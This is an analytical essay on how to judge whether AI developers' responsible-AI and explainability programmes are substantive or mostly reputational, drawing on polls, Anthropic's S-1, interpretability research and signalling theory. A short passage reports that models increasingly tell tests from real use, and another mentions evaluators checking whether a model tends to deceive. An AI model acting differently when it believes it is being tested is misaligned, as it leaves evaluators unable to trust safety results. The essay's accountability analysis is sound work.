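# Reputation and substance in AI developers' explainability and responsible-AI programmes

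## What these programmes are and what has to be judged

A responsible-AI programme is a developer's organised work on fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, together with the related staff, policies and publications. Such programmes address a common complaint about modern artificial intelligence, that nobody can see why a system does what it does. They also win goodwill from customers, recruits, investors and regulators. A company's reputational incentive is the gain it expects from being seen as responsible, or the loss it expects from being seen as careless.

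Responsible-AI programmes are now common. In the business survey behind Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the share of companies with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. A buyer, regulator or prospective employee therefore learns very little from the existence of a policy, and has to judge whether the programme does anything beyond winning goodwill.

### Why modern AI is opaque

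In an ordinary computer program, a person wrote the rules. If a bank's software refuses loans to applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income, an auditor can find that rule in a line of code. A neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and image generators, has no such line. It passes data through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that during training an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so the model learns patterns from examples instead of relying on hand-written instructions. The result is a very long list of numbers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei repeats the description of these systems by Chris Olah, his fellow co-founder of the developer Anthropic, as "grown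 more than they are built".

The people who build a network can see little more of what is going on inside it than the people who use it. On this basis, *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes the opacity of machine learning from shallower kinds, where experts can see what is going on but users can't.

A system can also be closed to outsiders because its owner keeps it secret. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper on machine learning in astronomy, takes this distinction from the researcher Cynthia Rudin. One example is a tool that courts use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. Its documentation indicates that people could follow the model, but only those with proprietary access can inspect it. The distinction matters when judging a company because secrecy is a choice. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of developers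 led from Stanford University, companies disclose least about their training data, the computing power they train with, and what happens once people use their models. A developer may have legal or competitive reasons to withhold information about its training data, but the difficulty of understanding neural networks is not a reason to withhold it.

Weights have also become somewhat easier to read. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) recounts earlier results in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra named the game that a small network had learned to play, and raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. The paper's own experiments gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small image-recognition networks as plain text, with no tools and no way to run them. Claude correctly identified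 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs of animals and vehicles. But it also named CIFAR-10 for networks trained on pictures of fast food, and it mistook a nearly perfect classifier of satellite images for one that sorted animal photos. Models can now interpret other models' weights, sometimes usefully, but a fluent interpretation can be wrong, and these networks are tiny compared with a commercial system.

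Some philosophers doubt that people need to understand the inner workings of a black box. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* discusses the view that people can establish its reliability without that understanding. This seems right for a system whose tests resemble its use, but it is weaker for general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that pre-release tests do not reliably predict real-world risk, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

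### What developers offer in response

Most people encounter these programmes through the explanation attached to an output. Explainability is the ability to give people an understandable reason for an AI system's output. Stanford HAI gives the example of a fraud detector that shows investigators which factors counted most towards an alert, and gives the merchant a plain-language explanation of why a transaction was flagged and what to do next. Many such reasons are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the output, and they may not match how the system reached it. When a user asks a chatbot to justify an answer, the chatbot just generates more text. Stanford HAI also notes that nobody has the standardised data needed to track explainability over time, so a company that announces an improvement has no standard measure to support it.

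Developers also document their models, usually in a model card, which is published with the model and describes its abilities, its limits and the tests it went through. Model cards are now numerous enough that Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns them into a set of trading cards for comparing what laboratories disclose and where the gaps are. Across seven leading models from 2025, Stanford HAI found that nearly all the developers reported results on standard capability tests, while most of the entries for safety and fairness tests were blank. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of the safety and fairness tests. Stanford HAI also makes the fair point that the laboratories do run internal tests but rarely publish them in a form that outsiders can compare.

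In an older kind of programme, a company publishes ethics principles and sometimes appoints a board to advise on applying them. Google announced an outside advisory council in March 2019 to help it apply its AI Principles, and dissolved it nine days later after criticism of its membership. The council was to meet four times a year, and Google's research teams would have been free to ignore its advice.

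Safety frameworks are more specific. Each is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for as its models grow more capable, and what it intends to do when it finds them. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with one, more than double the number at the start of that year. Most of these commitments remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

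Other research, called mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. In Amodei's account, researchers first found single units in image models that responded to recognisable things, such as a car or a wheel. Looking for such units in language models mostly failed, because a model stores more concepts than it has units and so mixes many concepts in each one. A technique from signal processing, the sparse autoencoder, then let researchers find combinations of units that match one concept, which they call features. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model, though Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more.

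Features connect into circuits. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". Researchers can also amplify a feature to see what it does. After Anthropic amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a plausible label, because it shows that the feature affects the output.

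Companies and journalists often speak of explainability and mechanistic interpretability together, but different people reward them. A rejected borrower wants a reason, and so does the lender's lawyer: Amodei points out that the law requires explainable decisions in mortgage assessment, which keeps opaque systems out of that market. A map of features gives the borrower nothing. A safety evaluator has the opposite need, because a plain-language reason for one decision does not help much in finding out whether a model tends to deceive. The natural audience for the research is other scientists, officials worried about dangerous models, and possible recruits. (Amodei's essay mentions open positions on Anthropic's interpretability team.)

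Audience seems to matter for documentation as well. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four developers that sell only to other businesses scored around five times as many points for disclosing what goes into building a model as developers that sell wholly or partly to consumers. Four companies are a small group, however, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, written by the index's researchers, puts more weight on each company's own priorities than on industry-wide incentives.

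### Substance, symbols and "washing"

Substantive effort is work that changes what a company builds, releases or withholds. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and they released those models with additional safeguards. The work changed what they released, though people may disagree about whether the safeguards were enough.

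Symbolic effort changes how people see a company but not what it builds, releases or withholds. Sponsoring a lecture series on AI ethics would be an example, and it isn't dishonest. A company is ethics washing when it presents symbolic effort as substantive. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) gives the example of a company that publishes an AI ethics pledge but has no policy, board or audits to support it.

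This is a demanding test for research. Even a first-rate interpretability paper is symbolic in this sense until it affects a model. Research can take years to reach a product, so the verdict needs to include a date.

Safetywashing is presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer that trains a larger model and advertises it as progress on AI safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the word more loosely and treats this as only one form of safetywashing. The narrow sense is more useful to an outsider because measurement can show whether it applies, and "ethics washing" already covers the other forms.

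All these words descend from "greenwashing". The biologist Jay Westerveld coined that term in 1986 for the hotel industry's habit of asking guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet, when reuse also cut the laundry bill. From the late 2010s critics of technology companies carried the idea over to AI. Elsayed finds a common mechanism, which is that the company knows more than its audience and the audience has trouble checking technical claims. (Elsayed's main subject, "AI washing", is a neighbouring practice in which a firm exaggerates how much AI its products contain.)

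A commenter on *Beware safety-washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the comparison because anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety. The objection is a good one, and it rules out judging a programme by its distance from an agreed right answer. Readers can still make a more modest comparison between what a company told the public it would do and what it then did.

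### Motive and effect

Arguments about these programmes tend to confuse why a company does something with whether it works, and some definitions include the same confusion. The Carnegie Council, a research organisation concerned with ethics in international affairs, defines ethics washing as "feigning ethical consideration" to improve how others see a person or organisation. To apply this definition, an outsider would have to know what executives privately think.

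The hotel towels show why the two questions need separate answers. The hotels had a selfish reason for the request, but it probably still saved some water. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic messages and praised Hitler shortly after an update that relaxed its safety filters. Amid public outrage, xAI removed the content and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. Whatever the company's motive, withholding part of its product was a substantive response, though late and brief. Conversely, every member of Google's 2019 council could have cared deeply about ethics and still changed nothing with the powers they were offered.

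A dispute from the autumn of 2026 shows how easily people end up arguing about different questions. Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, warning that AI models might soon be able to take over the entire internet. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called his remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive indication that Anthropic was restraining its own development. A month later Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argued against cynics who think such warnings are meant to hype the product, distract from present harms or get competitors banned. His evidence includes a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster from AI at 10% or more. He adds that the company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies.

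Alexander's evidence makes it hard to believe that the fear was invented for marketing. It does not address Legum's complaint about conduct, and both writers could be right, since people can be sincerely alarmed and still carry on as before.

Motives also change while the work continues. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei cited Anthropic's early investment in interpretability as a sign of commitment because it had little or no commercial value at the time. In his essay he writes that the company will try to use interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", and challenges competitors to invest more if they don't want that to happen. The later motive does not affect the quality of the research.

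A programme can affect the product and still be a mistake. Stanford HAI cites recent studies in which training a model to do better on one aspect of responsible AI made it worse on another. For instance, gains in safety reduced accuracy. But a programme that changes nothing cannot make a model safer, so it makes sense to look for change first.

Motive is still worth knowing, because it helps predict when a company will keep going and when it will stop. The place to begin is therefore with how public distrust turns into a commercial motive, and under what conditions that motive produces real safety work. After that an outsider can make six checks, in this order:

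1. Turn each public commitment into indicators, meaning yes-or-no criteria whose fulfilment people can check, and read the published scorecards with the same care.
2. Find out which of the company's statements carry a legal penalty if they are false.
3. Test whether the explanations offered to users and buyers match what the model does.
4. Check whether a safety score measures anything more than general capability.
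5. Look at what the company did when keeping a commitment became expensive.
6. Establish who inside the company can change or stop a release, and what reviewers with access have found.

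## How public distrust of opaque AI becomes a commercial motive

Polls from 2025 and 2026 show a lot of unease about AI in the United States, Britain and Germany, and little trust in the companies that build or use it. Pew Research Center (2026) has tracked Americans' general feelings about AI since 2021, and it also asked about confidence in companies for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* draw on a joint survey by the two organisations. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers transparency. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) compares five countries, though Edelman is a public-relations firm with an interest in the subject. For *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute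 asked people in the UK to weigh explanations against accuracy.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | Whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited or more concerned | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | How much confidence they have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% not too much or none, 25% some, 8% more than that |
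| Gallup and Bentley University | US adults, 2026 | "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" | 27% a lot or some |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,397 US adults, March 2026 | Whether businesses are "doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI" | 76% no, 12% yes |
| Edelman | About 1,000 people in each of five countries, October 2025 | How much they trust AI, on a nine-point scale | Trust: China 87%, Brazil 67%, Germany 39%, UK 36%, US 32% |
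| Ada Lovelace Institute | 3,513 UK residents, 2024/25 | Whether an explanation matters more than accuracy when an AI system makes a decision | 62% always want an explanation, 8% put accuracy first |

In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52% the following summer, and it has barely moved since. The share with little or no confidence in companies was also 59% in 2024. Trust in businesses' use of AI has varied more. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) reports a rise from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, but trust has since slipped to 27%. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20% in one year.

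Developers published many principles, model cards and safety frameworks over the same period. Trust might have fallen further without them, but these numbers give a company little reason to expect that its programme will raise public confidence in AI.

It is also unclear how much of the distrust concerns opacity. In Pew's surveys, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure. A better explanation of a model's output would not relieve either worry. Quinnipiac asked whether businesses are open about using AI, and a company could satisfy many of those respondents by telling customers when they are dealing with AI.

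The UK survey comes closest to measuring whether people want explanations. The researchers told participants that AI systems aim to be faster and more accurate than people, but that it may not always be possible to explain their decisions. Even then, very few put accuracy first. However, the 62% who always wanted an explanation seems to include 37% who wanted humans to make the decisions, which no explainability feature can provide. When asked separately what would make them more comfortable with AI, 65% chose a right to appeal against its decisions. Many people may want a reason mainly to dispute it.

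### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies seldom describe publicly how their reputation affects their income, but they come closest when they sell shares. A company going public in the United States must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which includes a long list of risks to the business. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

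Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models. Anthropic warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might then delay purchases, decide against them, or demand extra contractual protections.

This is good evidence that Anthropic sees a link between reputation and revenue, but it does not show how large the effect is. Lawyers tend to include any risk investors might later complain about, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes most filings of this kind as repetitive boilerplate. The example also suggests that responsibility does not always help sales. Anthropic got into the dispute by limiting what customers could do with its models, a decision that may attract some buyers and put off others.

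SpaceX, whose business includes the chatbot Grok, published a prospectus earlier in 2026. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*, SpaceX warned that Grok's brashness and its capacity to produce "nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" might bring "reputational damage" or a backlash from users and advertisers. Gizmodo found no mention in the prospectus of opposition to AI itself. By contrast, CNBC's sources expected Anthropic to list public hostility to AI and data centres as a key risk.

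A company known for caution and a company known for provocation both tell investors that a bad reputation could cost the company money. Nearly all developers therefore have a reputational incentive, and knowing that a particular developer has one does little to predict its response. That response depends more on whose good opinion the developer needs and on what those people do when they lose trust.

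### Consumers

Consumers give a developer subscriptions, advertising income and a large base of habitual users. Switching chatbots takes minutes, so in principle consumers can reward or punish a developer within days, but the available evidence suggests that they mostly don't do so because of trust.

AI use has grown while trust has stayed low. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of US adults used ChatGPT in February 2026, up from 34% a year earlier, although the wording of the question had changed. In Quinnipiac's poll, 51% had used AI to research something they were curious about, up from 37% in 2025, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. Younger adults use chatbots more than older people but expect worse from AI. Siena University's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI* (2026), a survey of 810 New York State residents, found that people under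 50 were much more likely to pay for an AI subscription.

Consumers do not seem to choose AI brands for their reputation for safety either. In February 2026, seven months after Grok produced antisemitic posts, 8% of Americans used it and 6% used Anthropic's Claude. Other factors also affect these figures, including price, advertising and Grok's integration into the social network X. But if safety strongly attracted ordinary consumers, the effect would probably be clearer.

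Distrust may matter more among people who don't yet use AI. Edelman asked people who used it less than once a month for their reasons, and 70% of those in the United States chose either worries about their data or distrust of the technology. But they could choose several reasons, and 55% chose lack of interest or lack of access. Among Americans who never use chatbots, Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% the use of their personal information, and 45% doubts about accuracy. Two-thirds thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Better privacy terms or fewer errors could win over some of these people, but many don't want the product.

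Edelman presents trust as a cause of enthusiasm for AI. In its statistical model, people who trust AI are about 16% more likely to be enthusiastic adopters. But the same poll also contains evidence that finding AI useful may lead people to trust it. In the four countries other than China, people who said generative AI had helped them understand complex ideas were 36 to 45 percentage points more likely to trust it than people who had noticed no effect. If trust comes from a useful product, a company could earn more of it by improving the product than by explaining how it works.

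In Edelman's poll, only 27% of Americans trusted chief executives to tell the truth about generative AI, compared with 53% for scientists or AI researchers. This gap helps explain why companies publicise their research, since interpretability papers let them address the public through researchers rather than executives.

### What people will pay for an explanation

Experiments give a more favourable picture than the figures on chatbot use. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants played a game in which they received financial advice, some of it from an AI adviser, with or without an explanation. On day 14 the advice stopped being free. Participants who had received no explanation were willing to pay about 1.01 game coins on average, while those whose AI adviser came with an explanation were willing to pay about 1.77, or 76.5% more.

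The result depended somewhat on the type of explanation. It was statistically clear for a general account of the adviser and for an explanation based on its performance, but borderline for one based on features, the information used to make a prediction. The researchers conclude that short and simple explanations had the greatest effect, which is more encouraging for a company selling explanations than for a buyer who needs accurate ones.

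*Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* used another method, conjoint analysis. Participants choose repeatedly between versions of a product, here a personal AI assistant, that differ in price and features, and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature is worth to them. As the title indicates, people would pay more for explainability but not for a smaller energy footprint, so they don't pay extra for everything that sounds responsible. The choices were hypothetical, though, and people may choose differently with their own money.

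*Preference for explainable AI* reports more recent experiments with a more realistic decision. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and helped to allocate actual $10,000 loans. They could choose whether to see an AI prediction and its explanation. Some received a fixed bonus of $0.50, and others could earn $1.00 if the borrower repaid. A second experiment measured how much participants would pay for an explanation. Participants named the most they would pay, a random draw set the price, and they bought the explanation only if the price was no higher than their limit. They therefore had no reason to misstate what the explanation was worth to them.

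The registration of *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* lists decisions to avoid information among the study's main outcomes. The borrower profiles included race and gender, and a lender who buys a profitable model and suspects that it relies on something improper may prefer not to find out.

People can also want an explanation for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. In *Value of AI Explanations*, Chan (2025) designed an experiment to separate curiosity, a sense of control, and the practical value of combining an explanation with what one already knows to make a better prediction. A false explanation can satisfy curiosity and give a feeling of control, but it would be much less useful for improving a prediction. A company gains from all three, so customers' willingness to pay gives it only a partial reason to make its explanations faithful.

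None of this research tracks customers who leave one commercial AI product for a better-explained rival. The experiments make it plausible that buyers value explanations somewhat, but they do not show that offering explanations has increased any developer's sales.

### Business buyers

Business buyers have stronger reasons to care because they must answer to other people. A lender needs a lawful reason for each refusal, and a company that advertises with AI must consider how its customers will react. According to Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), 49% of Americans view AI-made advertisements negatively and 19% positively. McKinsey's *Building AI trust* gives the example of software that ranks job applicants. The EU's AI Act treats such software as high-risk and requires information about its capabilities, its limitations and the logic behind its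 decisions.

In such cases, as in mortgage lending, the developer gains access to a market. That access probably takes months, since large organisations put new suppliers through legal and security reviews, but a scandal can stall a purchase much sooner. Anthropic described this kind of loss when it warned of delayed and abandoned purchases.

Businesses are still more likely to express concern about explainability than to act on it. In McKinsey's 2024 survey, 40% of respondents called explainability a key risk in adopting generative AI, but only 17% said they were working to reduce it. Those figures are now two years old, and regulation may have changed some businesses' views since.

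Recent sales also suggest that customers put capability first. Mowshowitz connects Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 with several models that users disliked and with strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions problems over data retention with Anthropic's Fable model. This is one commentator's interpretation, and other explanations are possible, such as seasonal demand. If he is right, customers reacted to product quality within a few months. The only trust issue he lists is the supplier's handling of data, which a buyer can settle in a contract without understanding how the model works internally.

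Vendors and consultancies give a simpler explanation, which is best read as a sales argument. McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI, writes that customers and employees won't use AI systems whose outputs they don't trust, but Quinnipiac's respondents do use AI they distrust. McKinsey also describes Anthropic as betting that investment in explainability will distinguish it from other developers. That is a reasonable account of the strategy, but McKinsey offers no sales figures to show that it has worked.

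Some sellers put a number on the commercial benefit of transparency. Monetizely's *The AI Explainability Cost* claims that transparent AI products cost 15–30% more than comparable black boxes, attributing the figure to a 2023 Gartner study. Monetizely's *How to Price AI Agents with Explainable AI Features* claims that businesses will pay 18–30% more, attributing that figure to Deloitte. Both figures need checking against the original research before anyone relies on them. Even if the first is correct, the premium would not all be profit, because Monetizely says it partly reflects higher costs.

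Other firms use public distrust of AI to market their services. In *Only 26% of People Trust AI*, Appalach AI tells small businesses to "be loud" about using AI responsibly, calls the trust they earn a competitive edge, and offers its consulting services. Richard Edelman (2025), who runs the public-relations firm Edelman, wrote of "a soft underbelly of the AI boom" when he presented his firm's poll in *Fortune*. The polls showing that people distrust AI may be sound, but the claim that trust programmes pay for themselves needs separate evidence.

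### Recruits

A developer that researchers respect can hire people who would otherwise join a rival or stay at a university, and perhaps pay them less. This advantage builds up over months and years, but the developer can lose it faster if a group of staff resign together.

There is less public evidence about recruits than about any other audience. Opinion polls help little because the few thousand people developers most want to hire are very different from the average respondent. Developers do not usually publish how many candidates reject their offers, or why. Anthropic uses its interpretability research to recruit, but measuring the effect would require asking both the candidates who accepted and those who went elsewhere how much the safety work influenced their decision.

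Recruits are probably harder to impress with symbolic effort than consumers are. Many can judge the research for themselves, and once hired they can see whether anyone acts on it. Anthropic also plans to give employees other than its co-founders a special class of stock, with votes on certain limited matters. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and can elect most of the board. If Anthropic attracts staff by talking about safety, it will also be giving some votes to people who took that talk seriously.

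### Investors

A good reputation could help a company get more capital from investors, on better terms, when it raises money or sells shares. Anthropic tells investors about its commitment to safety, and the front of its S-1 describes its legal form, a public benefit corporation, as consistent with that commitment. Such a company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

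According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion, so its talk of safety has evidently not scared investors away. It is much harder to say that safety attracted them, because the company's extremely fast revenue growth gave them an obvious reason to invest.

Two readers of the filing formed nearly opposite views of its frankness. Nolan thought it contained perhaps the wildest risk disclosures that any company going public had made, including the warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. They may disagree partly because Nolan compares Anthropic with other companies selling stock, while Mowshowitz writes for people who already know what Anthropic usually says about itself.

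In the filing, Mowshowitz finds, Anthropic says it will not slow development on its own and argues that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. If he is right, this suggests that Anthropic does not expect investors to pay more for costly safety work, since a company that did would have good reason to emphasise how much it was prepared to spend. Investors may well value a safety programme as protection against lawsuits, bans and lost customers, and still worry about one that delays a product.

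Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everybody else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. A prospectus is written for investors, so the format encourages this focus, but the complaint identifies a real gap. Investors take harm to the public into account only if it later hurts the company, and some harms never do.

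### Lawmakers

A developer with a good reputation may persuade lawmakers to wait, to accept voluntary commitments, or to write rules that it already meets. The potential gain is large, because a single law can affect every product a company sells, but it is slow to arrive and very hard to prove. When a legislature does nothing, an outsider can rarely tell whether the reason was the company's reputation, lobbying, or a crowded calendar.

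Public opinion gives lawmakers little reason to hold back from regulating AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. In the UK, 72% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years before. But Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, compared with 59% for companies. A developer can therefore argue that it understands the technology better than any regulator would, and part of the public may agree.

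A reputation for safety can also make a company a political target. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its position could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". By this account, the company's stance on safety may lose it the goodwill of some officials, at least while they are in power.

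Opinion on AI companies has become more partisan. In 2024, Democrats and Republicans had similar levels of confidence in them. By February 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Over the same period, the share of Republicans without confidence in government regulation of AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. A developer that wants lawmakers' trust now has to win it from two parties whose views are diverging, and an election can change which party matters more.

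## When a reputation motive produces real safety work and when it does not

Customers, investors and lawmakers can't directly observe how much a developer cares about safety, so they have to infer it from what the developer publishes and releases. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s. Their models help explain why the same reputational incentive leads one company to hold back a product and another to publish a page of principles.

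### Signals and their costs

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers an employer who can see an applicant's education but cannot tell before hiring how productive the applicant will be. In its numerical example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Education does not affect productivity, but it costs the more productive workers half as much, perhaps because they find studying easier.

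Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. The weaker workers would spend 1.5 to gain 1 in wages, so they don't study. The stronger workers would spend only 0.75 for the same gain, so they do. Educated applicants are therefore better, as the employer expected. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this result. With a lower requirement both groups study, and with a higher one neither does.

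Spence's education example works only because the signal is easier to acquire for people who have the quality the employer wants. Otherwise everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Spence also notes that applicants need not think of their education as a signal. Similarly, a company might delay a product simply because it is worried, and still reveal something about its priorities. But a signal may achieve nothing else, as with education in the example, so a company could spend a great deal on a safety programme that makes no model safer.

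*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies these ideas to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or financial loss. Under Spence's stricter condition, a costly signal is an action that shows a company's priorities because a company with other priorities would lose too much by taking it.

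### Two imaginary developers

Suppose two developers, one careful and one indifferent to harm, are each about to release a new model. A reputation for responsibility is worth 50 to either of them in sales, recruits and goodwill, and publishing a set of ethics principles costs 1. Both developers publish, so outsiders can't tell from the principles which one is careful.

Delaying the release to fix a safety problem costs 60 in lost business and earns a reward of 50. The careful company values the avoided harm at 30, which lowers its net cost to 30, so it delays. The indifferent company places no value on the avoided harm, so its cost stays at 60 and it does not delay.

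Now suppose the public becomes more worried about AI, and the reward rises to 70. The indifferent company then gains 10 by delaying, so both companies delay. In general, a company delays when the reward plus the value it places on the avoided harm is greater than the cost of the delay.

| Reward for being believed responsible | Careful company's gain from delaying | Indifferent company's gain from delaying | Who delays |
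| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 + 30 − 60 = −10 | 20 − 60 = −40 | Neither |
| 50 | 50 + 30 − 60 = +20 | 50 − 60 = −10 | Only the careful company |
| 70 | 70 + 30 − 60 = +40 | 70 − 60 = +10 | Both |

Stronger public concern therefore leads to more safety work, but it also makes that work weaker evidence of a company's motives. A regulator who only wants to prevent harm should prefer the reward of 70. A prospective employee who wants to know how a company will behave when nobody is watching learns more when the reward is 50.

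The high reward for delaying may not last, because once people notice that every company delays, they have no reason to treat a delay as proof of good character. The employer in Spence's model similarly revises its beliefs after seeing how its recruits perform. But companies can still have an incentive to delay, because one that skips an expected delay looks reckless. Something similar has probably happened to responsible-AI policies, which are now so common that lacking one might raise questions.

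### Why an old sacrifice may not predict the next one

CSET distinguishes four kinds of cost. A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that it would suffer for breaking, such as a promise to test its models. Sunk costs are money spent at the start, for example on testing facilities. Instalment costs come later, as with continuing verification of a system. Reducible costs come at the start, but the company can offset them over time. CSET's examples of these include investment in more interpretable models.

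This last example affects how much credit a developer should get for interpretability research. If Amodei is right that Anthropic's early work had almost no commercial value, a company indifferent to safety would not have paid for it. Now that interpretability may be profitable, such a company might fund the same research, so the research is weaker evidence of a developer's priorities.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty they describe, which they call a "type shift", also applies to companies. A signal shows what the sender wants now, but the decision-makers may later leave or change their minds. A company that sells shares, replaces its directors or loses a founder may no longer have the priorities that led to an earlier sacrifice.

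In a "power shift", the sender's situation changes so much that losses that once mattered look small beside the new gains. Suppose the careful developer's next model is ten times as valuable. Delaying it would cost the company 600, and the company values the avoided harm at 300. If the reward for being believed responsible is still 70, a delay would leave the company 230 worse off, so it releases the model. The company has not lied, and it cares as much as before in proportion to the stakes, but the reward for its reputation is now too small to make up the difference between the cost of delay and the value of the avoided harm.

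Large developers have a stronger reason to be honest than the job applicants in Spence's signalling model. Spence assumed that applicants enter the market too rarely to invest in a reputation for reliable signals. A handful of AI companies repeatedly deal with the same customers and officials as they release models, and those people may trust a company's next promise less if it broke the last one.

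### How far one piece of evidence should move a judgement

Outsiders rarely know what a company gave up to take an action, but they can still estimate how much the action should count as evidence that a programme is substantive. They can use a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the programme is substantive divided by its probability if the programme is symbolic. Multiplying the initial odds that the programme is substantive by this ratio gives the updated odds.

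Take someone who starts from even odds, or a 50% chance. Suppose that 95% of substantive programmes publish principles, and so do 90% of symbolic ones. The ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, and seeing the principles raises the chance to 95/(95 + 90), or about 51%. Suppose also that 40% of substantive programmes have delayed a release and credited the delay to safety, compared with 8% of symbolic ones. That ratio is 5, and seeing such a delay raises the chance to 40/(40 + 8), or about 83%. (A company with a symbolic programme may have such a delay on its record because it postponed a product for some other reason, such as a shortage of computing power, and gave safety as the explanation.)

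These percentages are invented, and reasonable people could choose others. But publishing principles is weak evidence that a programme is substantive unless many symbolic programmes publish none. The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who begins with only a 20% chance that the programme is substantive would reach about 56% after learning of the delay.

Missing evidence also matters, sometimes more than evidence that is present. With the same figures, 5% of substantive programmes and 10% of symbolic ones publish no principles, so finding none lowers the chance that a programme is substantive from 50% to about 33%, a much larger change than finding them produces. The absence of a delay lowers it only to about 39%, because most substantive programmes haven't made one either.

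A long list of weak signals does not help much. Even if they were independent, ten documents, each with the same ratio as the principles, would raise the chance from 50% to only about 63%. In practice the documents are not independent, because a communications team that has published one will probably publish several.

### Work that outsiders cannot see

The example of the two developers treats safety work as a single action. A real programme includes many tasks, and outsiders see only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, examined what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer rewards only those it can measure.

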